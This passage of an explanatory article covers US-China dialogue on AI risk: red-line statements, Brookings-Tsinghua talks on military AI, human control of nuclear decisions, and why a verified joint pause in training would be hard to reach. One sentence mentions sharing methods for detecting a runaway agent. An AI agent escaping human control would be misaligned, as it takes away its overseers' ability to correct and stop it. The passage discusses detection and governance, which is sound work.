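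These meetings have given both sides a common vocabulary. The Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, for example, also uses red lines. But the statements are not binding, and neither government has turned them into law.

Unofficial talks on military AI, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019, may have had more influence. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject that experts from both countries had discussed for years. It is hard to show that the experts caused the statement, which Brookings notes was not a formal agreement. The Shenzhen agreement extends the same principle to other military decisions, so the principle has at least outlasted Biden's presidency.

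Brookings recommends a similar approach for the official dialogue, with regular exchanges about particular risks instead of a negotiation. Each side would explain how it assesses and reduces a danger that both recognise. In the racing model, telling rivals about each other's capabilities can increase the danger. Sharing a method for detecting a runaway agent is different because it makes safety easier to achieve without revealing who is ahead.

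### Whether rivalry rules out agreement

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

The rivalry did not prevent every agreement in November. Washington announced the rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting and Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still agreed on military AI. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced an agreement on nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine and Iran, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Bessent insisted that competition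 had "nothing to do with" keeping a human involved in major military operations.

These agreements require little sacrifice, since neither government gives up chips, models or customers by promising to talk after an accident. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach, because each side would lose something real if the other cheated. Training happens inside private data centres, and no system yet exists for one country to inspect another's. According to a Fudan University article, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would achieve little and that leading labs in several countries would have to stop together under effective verification. That would require both the United States and China to take part.

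The most promising shared interest may be keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, who threaten both countries. Esposito (2026), in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, saw the Beijing summit as recognition of that interest but doubted it would lead to verifiable treaties. Open weights are one obstacle, because a rule against publishing models with strong hacking skills would affect Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which already keep their best models closed. Beijing would have reason to ask for something in return, such as access to chips, which Washington has so far treated as part of the competition.
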